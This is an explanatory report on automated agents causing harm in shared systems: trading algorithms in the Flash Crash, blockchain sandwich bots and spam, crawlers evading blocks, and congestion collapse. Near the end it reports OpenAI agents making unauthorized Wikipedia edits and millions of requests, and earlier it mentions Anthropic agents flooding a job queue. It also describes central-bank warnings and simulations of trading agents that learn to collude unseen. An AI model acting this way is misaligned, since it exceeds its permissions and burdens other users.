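Romero notes that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and more liquid. There is good evidence that automation in general did this. In a 2011 study, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld examined the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic quotes, which began at different times for different shares in 2003. They found that spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading increased, especially for large companies. Because the introduction was staggered, an unrelated market change is unlikely to explain the result.

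Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has clearly lowered costs, but they add that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when the speed race was at an early stage. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from replacing people on a trading floor with programs, and little from the later race from milliseconds to microseconds.

Fast traders also correct prices. If news reaches Chicago first, a program that buys underpriced shares in London moves the London price to where it should be. Someone has to make this correction, and market makers with fast programs can also do it by updating their own quotes. The dispute is over whether the fastest program should earn a profit for correcting the price a few microseconds before the next one.

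### The crash of 6 May 2010

Latency arbitrage takes small sums from many trades. Interacting programs contributed to a much more sudden loss on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account of this Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures regulator (CFTC) and securities regulator (SEC). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of trading in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 then worth a little over $50,000.

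Markets were already volatile that day, and buyers had become scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The program's target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

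Its designers were in effect using trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. This usually works because a busy market tends to have many buyers. It stopped working when high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often but hold little at any time, began to trade mostly with one another.

These traders were among the first to buy the contracts that the program sold. According to the official account, as quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), they accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce their risk. In the same period they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total. The price of the E-mini fell by about 3%.

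The circulation then intensified further. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes figures showing that, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

If investors trade 10,000 contracts in one minute, the selling program will try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders also pass 10,000 contracts among themselves, it will try to sell 1,800, even though investor demand has not grown. According to the official account, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using a mixture of manual and automated trading, but on 6 May the program took about 20 minutes.

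By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini's order book contained buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

The damage had meanwhile spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people and programs made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of the sellers were ordinary investors who had left instructions to sell automatically if the price fell to a certain level. Most prices had recovered by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades. Otherwise, investors who had sold at the bottom would have been left with their losses.

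### Disputes over the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the trading business did not accept the official explanation. The Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market defended the seller. In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It called the orders legitimate and said market sentiment had been evident well before they arrived.

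These percentages are a weak defence because they are based on volume, the measure the program had wrongly relied on. A more useful comparison is between the sale and what buyers were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on 6 May and the three days before, high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought, far more than these intermediaries would hold. Other traders bought most of the difference, probably while selling shares, which is one way the fall could have spread to the stock market.

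Themis Trading, a broker and critic of high-frequency trading, blames the hot potato trading rather than the seller, arguing that a market should be able to absorb a seller that accounts for 9% of volume. It notes that the program sold only 35,000 contracts while prices fell and the other 40,000 as they recovered. Of the first 35,000, it sold 18,000 by accepting standing bids and 17,000 by posting its own offers.

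Nanex, a market data company, went further and claimed that the program had never accepted a standing offer. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept standing offers. Their figure agrees with Themis's count and contradicts Nanex's claim. A seller that waits for buyers can still depress the price, because the buyers it attracts no longer need to buy from anyone else.

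Kirilenko and colleagues compared how 16 high-frequency accounts adjusted their holdings as prices moved, second by second, and found the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. The pattern did change for slower market makers. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

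If that is right, none of the fast programs had to malfunction or change strategy. Selling unwanted contracts quickly is a sensible way to limit risk when there are plenty of buyers, but on 6 May the buyers were often other fast programs trying to do the same. This resembles what Manheim calls accidental steering, although the data show only that holdings and prices moved together, not which caused the other.

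### Spoofing

Kirilenko and colleagues studied completed trades, so their data did not include orders that traders posted and then cancelled. *Spoofing* is posting such orders to mislead other traders. In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by spoofing.

According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao's software posted large offers to sell E-minis a little above the current price and moved them with the price so that buyers would almost never reach them. On 6 May these offers were worth up to about $200 million and made up at least a fifth of the sell orders in the book. So many sell orders could lead other programs to predict a fall in the price. If those programs then sold, Sarao could buy back more cheaply what he had already sold. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

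The guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but not that spoofing caused the crash. The authorities base their argument on the size of his orders and the imbalance they created in the hours before the crash. But he had used the same method on many other days without a crash, and he switched the software off at about 2:40, several minutes before the E-mini reached its lowest point. The large selling program also responded to trading volume rather than the order book, so his false orders could affect it only by leading others to trade.

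Spoofing and the general nervousness that day may still have made the market more fragile. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest another weakness, that traders may have temporarily stopped keeping the E-mini's price in line with the matching fund's. These explanations are compatible. With only one such crash to study, researchers cannot determine how far prices would have fallen without the large sale, the hot potato trading or the spoofing.

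### Warnings about agents that learn

Sarao deliberately used software to deceive other traders, but central banks now worry that a trading agent could learn harmful strategies that nobody chose. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that advanced trading models might identify and exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading in ways that set off or amplify price movements. A model might also learn that it earns more during market stress and act to make such stress more likely. The committee added that models could collude or manipulate markets without their human managers intending it or knowing about it.

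The committee's scenario is hypothetical, but parts of it have precedents. The Flash Crash shows that automated trading can amplify a fall in prices, and the Sarao case shows that traders can profit by misleading programs that read the order book. Neither is an example of an agent discovering such a strategy for itself.

The evidence that trading agents can learn to collude comes from simulation. In a 2025 working paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji placed Q-learning traders with private information in a model market. Without communicating, the agents learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. In some conditions, they held back because trading more aggressively would bring retaliation. In others, a flaw in how they learned led them to give up aggressive trading after a few bad results, even where it would have been profitable.

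Regulators would find it hard to detect either kind of restraint in real trading records. When people collude, investigators can look for messages in which the traders agree to it, but these agents send each other none. An exchange's records could show several programs trading cautiously at the same time, but programs that are only managing their risk would likely do the same.

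## Measurements of trading bots on public blockchains

Aquilina and colleagues needed private records from the exchange to count races in London, but anybody can download the record of every completed transaction on a public blockchain. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain together by adding transactions in batches, or blocks. The Ethereum blockchain also runs programs, some of which are exchanges where users can trade without a company to match their orders.

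Space in each block is scarce because its transactions can use only a limited amount of *gas*, a measure of computing work. Users offer a fee per unit of gas to have their transactions included. Before they are included, transactions usually wait in a public queue, where bots can read them and calculate their effects. Whoever produces the next block chooses which transactions go in and in what order. On Ethereum, miners did this until September 2022, when validators took over, who put up a deposit of ether, the network's currency.

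### A sandwich trade in numbers

*Maximal extractable value* (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* (2024) lists three common kinds on Ethereum. In arbitrage, a bot buys an asset on one exchange and sells it for more on another. In a liquidation, a bot repays a loan whose collateral has lost too much value and gets the collateral at a discount. In a sandwich trade, a bot buys just before a user's order and sells just after it.

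Sandwich trades work because many blockchain exchanges set prices by a fixed formula. The exchange holds a pool of two assets and keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, and a user submits an order to buy tokens for $1,000. A bot detects the order in the queue and places one transaction before it and another after it.

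| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot buys for $1,000 | 101,000 | 99,010 | Bot gets 990 tokens |
| User buys for $1,000 | 102,000 | 98,039 | User gets 971 tokens |
| Bot sells its 990 tokens | 100,980 | 99,029 | Bot gets $1,020 |

Before fees, the bot makes $20. Without the bot, the user would have received 990 tokens, about 2% more.

Users can limit the damage by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. If this user had set a minimum of 980, the order would have failed whenever the bot spent more than about $516 first, and the bot's profit would have been at most about $10. But ordinary price movements can also make an order with a strict minimum fail, so users usually set the minimum somewhat below the amount they expect, and the bot can read that minimum.

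A sandwich trade fits the definition of exploitation better than latency arbitrage does, since the bot itself moves the price against its victim.

### Fee-bidding wars

Several bots often want the same place in a block. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the idea of miner extractable value (MEV), studied how they compete for it. A bot that finds a profitable trade submits it with a fee, a rival submits the same trade with a higher fee, and the first bot raises its bid. The blockchain keeps only the bids that end up in a block, so the researchers ran six computers around the world for nine months to record the others as they passed through the network.

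In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Filling the offer was worth about 0.79 ether, or $267. Two bots competed to fill it, making 42 and 43 bids in less than 14 seconds. The bids started at about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. The miner built the block from the bids that stood after about five seconds, which were 134.02 and 133.76 gwei. The higher bidder paid a fee of about $5 and kept the rest. The miner also included the other bot's transaction, which failed, and collected a fee of about $1.50 for it.

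The bots kept bidding, up to 8,856 gwei, presumably because they had not yet received the block. At that price, the winner's fee would have been about 1 ether, more than the trade was worth.

These auctions resemble the contests for a fixed prize in which every bidder pays their bid, except that losers pay only part of theirs. They also wasted less than the simple contest model predicts. Across nearly 139,000 arbitrage trades, the median winner kept 65% of the value, although most of these trades had only one bidder. The fees went to miners, so they were not in themselves a loss to society.

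Failed transactions took up block space, so other users had to offer higher fees for the space that remained. JonahB, Maddiaa0 and NFTtaylor report in a newsletter that most of these bidding wars ended by early 2021, when miners adopted software that let bots bid privately. Losing bids then stayed out of the blocks, and ordinary users paid lower fees, though the newsletter includes no figure for the reduction.

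Daian and colleagues also warned that MEV could threaten the ledger. A blockchain stays consistent because miners normally earn most by adding to the newest block. If an earlier block contains a very profitable trade, a miner may earn more by producing a replacement for it and taking the trade. If miners with enough computing power then build on the replacement, payments that users thought were final can disappear.

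Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, calculated that a miner with 10% of Ethereum's computing power would profit from rewriting the ledger to capture any opportunity worth more than four times the normal block reward. The largest opportunity they found was worth $4.1 million, or 617 times the reward. The calculation shows that miners had an incentive to rewrite the ledger, but not whether any did. It no longer applies directly because Ethereum has replaced its miners with validators.

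### How much the bots have taken

Qin and colleagues searched 32 months of Ethereum's history, from December 2018 to August 2021, for sandwich trades, liquidations and arbitrage. They counted three transactions as a sandwich if they appeared in the right order in the same block, with the first two trading in the same direction and the third in the opposite direction. The first and third also had to come from the same address or go through the same program, and the amount the third sold had to be within 10% of the amount the first bought. To avoid counting profits twice, they matched each first transaction with only one third transaction.

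"Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value" found 750,529 sandwich attacks, in which a bot trades just before and just after someone else's trade to profit from the price change. They made a total profit of $174 million, or about $232 each. Attackers sent nearly a third of them privately to miners, and those made 46% of the profit. Sandwich attacks, liquidations and arbitrage together earned the bots $541 million.

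That total does not measure harm, because some of the trading it counts is useful. Arbitrage moves prices on different exchanges closer together, and exchanges that set prices by formula depend on it to stay near the market rate. Lenders need somebody to liquidate bad loans. Sandwich profits come more directly from users, but the attacker's profit can still differ from the victim's loss.

Many users now send their orders through private channels to hide them from bots. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 sandwich attacks on such orders on Ethereum in November and December 2024. The victims lost $409,237, an average of $131 per order, while the attackers made $293,786. Fees probably account for much of the difference.

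*No Place to Hide* (2026) has the broadest recent count of attacks, covering three years and six blockchains. It includes only attacks on orders with some form of protection, such as a private channel.

| Blockchain | Sandwiches of protected orders |
|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million |
| Tron | 38,567 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 |
| Base | 1,889 |

The study found no persistent attacks on the other two blockchains, Arbitrum and Monad. The attackers made a net profit of more than $346 million, or about $12 per sandwich attack.

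Private orders can leak in several ways. On Ethereum, some go through auctions that show their details to bots, which are supposed to trade only after the user. Since 2025, the victims have increasingly been users of a few applications, and *No Place to Hide* concludes that these applications are now the main source of exposure.

All such counts depend on rules for recognising a sandwich, and these can wrongly flag a bot that buys before a user and sells afterwards by coincidence. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) checked for such errors on *rollups*, cheaper blockchains that process transactions themselves and store a record on Ethereum. Most of the patterns that simple rules flagged were false positives, and the median net return was negative. Gogol and colleagues conclude that sandwiching is rare on rollups that hide pending orders, which fits the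 low count for Base, a rollup. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), researchers have also remeasured sandwiches on Ethereum and argued that earlier methods overcounted in some cases and undercounted in others.

### Traps for sandwich bots

A sandwich bot can itself be exploited, because it reacts predictably to large pending orders and must buy first. An opponent can create a decoy token and write the program that controls its transfers so that outsiders can buy the token but get little or nothing when they sell. If the opponent then submits a large order for the token, a careless bot will buy ahead of that order and lose most or all of the money it spent.

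Another kind of trap causes a bot to give an outside program permission to spend its funds. According to a headline in Protos' *Code is Law*, a sandwich bot called JaredFromSubway.eth lost $7.5 million to an "approvals honeypot", which, judging by its name, was probably a trap of this kind. Both kinds of trap are examples of what Manheim calls adversarial optimisation.

The best-documented attack on sandwich bots was in April 2023, when Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who ran an Ethereum validator, took about $25 million from three traders' bots in 12 seconds. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*, which relays a CoinDesk report, describes how they did it.

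The brothers first submitted eight bait orders, and the bots prepared to sandwich them. A bot that does this normally sends its purchase, the victim's order and its own sale as a package through an intermediary called a relay. The relay is supposed to keep the contents secret until a validator commits to the block by signing it. On its turn, the brothers' validator signed an invalid block header. The relay did not detect the error and revealed the contents. The brothers then built a different block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought. The bots could not resell these tokens for anything near what they had paid. The validator's penalty was about 1 ether.

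The bots' owners had assumed that the bait orders came from ordinary users and that the package would stay together. The first assumption made the bots easy to attract, but the brothers could split the package only because of the flaw in the relay's software.

### The criminal case

US prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 on charges of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. The prosecution argued that the bait orders and the invalid signature were lies the brothers told to get other people's money.

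The defence replied that the brothers had outsmarted other traders in a risky, unregulated market. Before the trial, their lawyers had also argued that Ethereum's rules allow MEV, according to Mondaq's *From MIT To Federal Trial*. The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. One juror said afterwards that they had struggled to find the right legal standard, IBTimes UK reported in *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*.

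Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. She ruled that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) summarises her reasoning. The bait orders were not a promise to the bots of a place in any particular package, and Ethereum executed them less than a minute later anyway. Prosecutors had also failed to show that a validator's signature is a promise of a valid block. It could equally be a commitment to either propose the block or accept a penalty.

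The judge distinguished the case from spoofing like Navinder Sarao's, which takes place on regulated markets whose rules forbid it, whereas Ethereum has no comparable terms of use. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she wrote that the question was not whether the brothers' conduct "was right or moral".

### Blind attempts on low-fee blockchains

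On rollups and other low-fee blockchains, bots do more damage by using up capacity than by sandwiching users. Most of these blockchains hide pending orders, which protects users but prevents arbitrage bots from seeing which trade is about to open a price gap. A bot that waits until the block is public will usually be too late, so bots instead submit small programs that check prices on many exchanges when they run, trade if they find a gap and otherwise do nothing.

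Flashbots, which builds auctions for transaction order, measured spam from trading bots on several rollups in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*. It counted a transaction as spam if it looked up exchange prices at least four times and moved no tokens. On OP Mainnet, spam used about 57% of all gas but paid only about 9% of the fees. On Base in February 2025, it used 56% of the gas and paid 14% of the fees.

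One bot on Base made about 350 failed attempts for every successful trade. Including those failures, it used about 132 million gas per success, while the trade itself can take as little as 200,000. One of its successful trades earned $0.12 and cost $0.02 in fees. At $0.02 per failure, 350 failures would cost $7, so to profit, the bot must pay much less for most failures or earn much more on other trades.

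Expanding capacity on the Base blockchain did little for users at first. In November 2024, Base processed 15 million gas per second, of which 12 million was not spam. It added another 11 million over the next four months, but spam accounted for almost all of the increase, and the non-spam share fell from 80% to about 46%.

Cheap capacity attracts waste because a bot keeps trying as long as its expected gain is greater than the fee. Suppose that the price gaps on a blockchain are worth *V* dollars an hour in total and each attempt costs *c* dollars. If new bots enter until there is no profit left, the number of attempts per hour, *N*, satisfies

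*N* × *c* = *V*, so *N* = *V*/*c*.

If the gaps are worth $1,000 an hour and each attempt costs 10 cents in fees, the bots make 10,000 attempts an hour. If the fee falls to 1 cent, they make 100,000. As in the contest for a fixed prize, the bots together spend about what the prize is worth, so cutting the fee to a tenth leads to ten times as much computing. Every computer that fully checks the blockchain must repeat this work.

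The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes free entry. Flashbots traced over 80% of the spam on Base to two operators, who could probably make fewer attempts and keep some of the profit. Fees also rise again as blocks fill up, which discourages some attempts but makes everyone else pay more. Flashbots says this prices out uses that need almost free transactions.

Some evidence supports both parts of the formula. After an upgrade to Ethereum in March 2024 made rollups cheaper, bots raised fees and failure rates on them, according to *It's time to talk about L2 MEV*. On 26 March, the average fee on Base briefly exceeded its pre-upgrade level. After February 2025, trading in joke cryptocurrencies declined, probably leaving fewer price gaps to exploit, and the capacity available to ordinary users on Base began to grow again. But many things changed on these blockchains at the same time,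 so neither episode is a clean test of the formula.

Flashbots proposes a private auction as the remedy, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. Independent estimates also show a large problem, but they differ on its size. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* attributes 51% of gas on Base and 55% on Optimism (OP Mainnet) to arbitrage bots in the first quarter of 2025, much of it for failed attempts, but only 7% on Arbitrum. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* estimates that spam used about a quarter of the gas on Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. The studies define spam differently and cover different periods, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

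The problem also occurs outside rollups. Blockworks' *Solana Has a Spam Problem. Can It Be Fixed?* quotes a practitioner's estimate that arbitrage used 60% of Solana's computing power and that 98% of the attempts failed. A bot loses almost nothing by trying again, and most of the burden falls on the system's other users, as with the job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded.

### Secret deals, hidden owners and missing rules

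Daian and colleagues found that, over time, competing bots more often raised their bids by 12.5%, the smallest increase that common Ethereum software would pass on. They explain this with a model in which two bots take turns making the smallest possible raise. If one bids too early or too high, the other immediately bids so much that neither can profit. For some settings typical of Ethereum, this strategy is an equilibrium, and it keeps fees low without any communication between the bots. But a blockchain doesn't record why an address acted as it did. A bot programmed only to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible might also choose the smallest raise, so the bids alone don't establish that the bots were cooperating.

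Explicit deals are even harder to detect. Many profitable trades attracted only one bidder. The other bots might have missed the opportunity, or their owners might have agreed privately to take turns, and the ledger would look the same either way. As more bidding moves to private channels, outsiders can observe less of it.

The number of addresses is a poor guide to the number of competitors. Qin and colleagues found that 11,289 addresses shared the profits they measured, but one person can control many addresses. Flashbots identified the two main operators on Base only by tracing where the profits of many seemingly separate spammers went. An operator who hid the movement of profits better would still look like several independent competitors.

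Researchers also cannot tell from the ledger how often bots would behave this way under stricter rules. Daian and colleagues note that front-running, or trading ahead of an order one knows is coming, is often illegal on regulated markets and has led to prosecutions. An exchange that knows its members can also fine or expel them, while the owner of a blockchain bot can usually start again under a new address. Sandwich trades are therefore probably much rarer where such rules apply. But races to trade first were common even on the London Stock Exchange, which is regulated and knows who its members are.

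## Records from shared networks, websites and servers

Bots on low-fee blockchains pay a small fee for each attempt, but on most networks and websites a request costs the sender almost nothing. The main limits on demand are therefore the capacity of the equipment and whatever limits programs place on their own requests.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, calls this the first in a series of "congestion collapses" on the internet. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* gives the low point as 320 bits per second, but Jacobson describes a drop by a factor of a thousand, which fits 40 better than 320.

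Computers on the internet send data in packets, and the receiver confirms what arrives. If the sender gets no confirmation before a timer runs out, it sends the packet again. In the 1980s, the standard advice was to set the timer to twice the average round-trip time. According to Jacobson, this worked only while the network was at most about 30% full. When a fraction ρ of the capacity is in use, the round-trip time and its variation both grow roughly in proportion to

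1/(1 − ρ),

which is 1.4 at 30% of capacity, 4 at 75% and 20 at 95%. On a busy network, the timers therefore ran out while packets were still waiting in a queue. The senders sent copies, which made the queues longer, so still more packets were late. Such a collapse can last, because the network stays full of copies and delivers only a small fraction of its normal traffic.

Jacobson reproduced the problem with four computers sharing a link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second. About 4,000 of the 11,000 packets they sent were repeats. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 and one got 0.5, while repeats used most of the rest. The computers tried to send 25% more than the link could carry, but Jacobson points out that they could still have filled it with useful data if they had resent only the packets that were actually lost.

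Resending a late packet is a sensible way for a sender to get its data through, but most of the harm falls on the other users of the link, as it does on the other harvesters in a commons. The network lost almost all its useful capacity, however, whereas the decline in the simple commons model is gradual.

### Senders that back off and senders that don't

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels repaired the sending programs without changing the network. Their version sets the timer more accurately, starts each transfer slowly and treats a lost packet as a sign that the network is full. After a loss, the sender halves the number of packets it allows in transit. Otherwise, it adds about one packet per round trip. When Jacobson ran the four transfers with this method of avoiding congestion, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and useful data filled the link.

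Suppose a link can hold 40 packets, and one sender has 30 in transit while another has 10. Both lose a packet and halve their numbers, to 15 and 5. They then add packets at the same rate until the link is full again, at 25 and 15. After the next loss and recovery they have 22.5 and 17.5, so the gap between them halves each time. But if the first sender never backs off, the second keeps halving its number at every loss until the first has nearly the whole link.

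Part of the repair also benefits the sender that adopts it. In one of Jacobson's tests, a single transfer without the slow start used only 35% of the available bandwidth and wasted the rest resending data. With the slow start, it wasted nothing and soon ran at full speed. But when a sender backs off from a full network, much of the benefit goes to others. Jacobson acknowledged that the senders' programs could keep total traffic within capacity but could not ensure fair shares.

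Floyd and Fall (1998), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated three connections that slow down when data is lost and one program that sends at a constant rate. As that program sent more, the other connections slowed down and left it the bandwidth. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, describes how users can gain an advantage more easily by opening several connections at once. If ten users each have one connection, each gets about 10% of the link. A user who opens ten while the others keep to one gets 10/19, or 53%. If everyone opens ten, each user gets 10% again, but traffic on the network now slows down less after each loss. Floyd warned that software makers competing to offer the fastest downloads could start this kind of escalation and leave the internet permanently congested.

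A sender can also do damage without gaining anything. In another simulation, the constant-rate program's packets also had to cross a second link with 9% of the shared link's capacity. The table gives each quantity as a percentage of the shared link's capacity.

| Program sends | Program delivers | Three others deliver | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5.2 | 92.7 | 97.9 |
| 17.5 | 8.4 | 77.3 | 85.7 |
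| 52.6 | 8.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| 87.6 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Once the second link is full, any extra data the program sends crosses the shared link and is then discarded by a router. The program could send more slowly and deliver just as much, but nothing makes it slow down unless it responds to the losses.

Floyd and Fall argued in 1998 that the internet had grown too large to rely on every developer's cooperation, and that routers should restrict connections that take a disproportionate share of bandwidth. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue behaved much like the senders of 1986, since they did not slow down when their requests were rejected.

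### Crawlers on public websites

A crawler is a program that visits a website's pages and copies their contents. Search engines have long used crawlers, and AI companies use them to collect training data. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report that demand for content from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has grown since early 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that the bandwidth used to download such files rose by 50% from January 2024, mainly because of crawlers.

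Bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve, according to slides from the Wikimedia Foundation. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve with few resources from copies in data centres near its readers. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anybody reads, which take more resources because they have to come from the main data centre. If the two percentages cover comparable traffic, a bot's page view causes about 3.4 times as much of this resource-intensive traffic as a person's.

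The extra load also leaves less spare capacity for sudden public interest. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Engadget notes that Wikimedia's systems should have coped with the increase.

Smaller projects have less capacity to spare. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025) reports that many open-source software projects are struggling with aggressive crawlers. Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting platform SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that dealing with crawlers took 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week. Code-hosting sites are especially vulnerable because they can generate a separate page for every past change to every file. A person might look at a few of these pages, but a crawler that follows every link makes the server generate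 them all.

Some museums, libraries and archives report similar problems. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) found that many online collections had been disrupted, some more than others.

### Blocking, evasion and proof of work

Older crawlers generally identified themselves and slowed down when a server began to return errors, much as Jacobson's senders do after losing a packet. Search engines also sent visitors to the sites they crawled. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) describes how this arrangement broke down. Many newer crawlers send requests as fast as they can and imitate ordinary browsers. Website owners responded by limiting requests from any one address or data centre. Crawler operators then began renting *residential proxies*, which route requests through the internet connections of private homes and phones. A proxy network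 can include hundreds of millions of addresses, so each address can stay below the limit while the crawler as a whole far exceeds it.

By March 2026, Wikimedia was blocking or slowing about 25% of all automated requests, up to billions a day. It had also begun to set general limits for programs that use its data services, with higher limits for those that identify themselves more reliably. Companies that need large amounts of data can use a separate service built for that.

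Some websites instead require visitors' browsers to do a small amount of work. Anubis, a free program that several open-source projects installed in 2025, sends the browser a piece of text. The browser must find a number that, combined with the text, produces a code beginning with a set number of zeros. It can only do this by trying one number after another. If each digit of the code has 16 possible values and the first four must be zero, the browser needs an average of 65,536 (16⁴) attempts.

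A person's computer usually passes the test in a few seconds at most. Simple crawlers fail because they don't run the code on the page. Niccolò Venerandi reported on the website LibreNews in 2025 that a site of the GNOME software project received 81,000 requests in about two and a half hours, and only 3% passed. Most of the rest presumably came from bots, though some may have come from people whose browsers blocked the code or who gave up.

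The computation the test requires is a weak deterrent to a determined crawler operator. A crawler needs about 66 billion attempts to pass the test a million times, and a program that makes 10 million attempts a second would finish in under two hours. The operator may therefore adapt easily, while people with slow phones wait longest.

This resembles a contest, because website owners spend money to keep crawlers out, crawler operators spend money to get in, and neither expense adds anything to the content. But the owners didn't choose to compete, and winning only restores the service they had before. Wikimedia's donors pay its share of the expense, volunteers lose time they could have spent on their projects, and readers have to prove that they are human. Crawler operators pay for proxies and computing but not for most of the load they cause.

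### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's servers

Crawlers follow fairly simple rules, but language-model agents now also send large numbers of requests. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) describes Wikimedia's findings, published on 5 October 2026, that agents run by OpenAI had made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages. The agents had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches Wikimedia's database of facts.

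Wikimedia said that this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites Wikimedia's incident report.

The published totals are too vague to show how much the agents contributed. Sending 500,000 queries evenly over a month would mean about one every five seconds, but sending them all in an hour would mean about 139 a second. The load also depends on how much computing each query requires. Wikimedia already blocks or slows up to billions of bot requests a day, so a few million ordinary page requests would hardly be noticeable, whereas a much smaller number of complicated database searches could overload a server.

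TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* describes the traffic as essentially an AI-powered "DDoS attack", a deliberate attempt to overload a server from many sources, and says it "likely" disrupted the servers. It adds that the agents may have used Wikimedia's pages to coordinate with one another, though Wikimedia had found no evidence of this. An agent that sends too many queries to get answers puts the same load on a server as an attacker does, but its owner could fix the problem by making it wait between requests.

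### The Wikipedia bots that seemed to fight

Researchers can misread logs too. Wikipedia has long used bots for routine editing, and an article, like the program in Anthropic's shared-codebase experiment, can have only one current version. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2017) measured how often bots undid one another's edits in Wikipedia's first ten years, across 13 languages. The researchers counted an edit as a reversal if it restored an earlier version of the page. On the English Wikipedia, bots reversed other bots' edits an average of 105 times each over the ten years, while people reversed other people's edits an average of 3 times. The researchers concluded that even bots designed to help could get into conflicts that lasted for years.

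The comparison exaggerates the difference between bots and people, because a bot can make far more edits than a person. More seriously, reversing an edit doesn't necessarily mean disagreeing with it.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis, but also read the explanations that bots attach to their edits and studied what the bots were supposed to do. They found that most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance, and that many were better described as cooperation.

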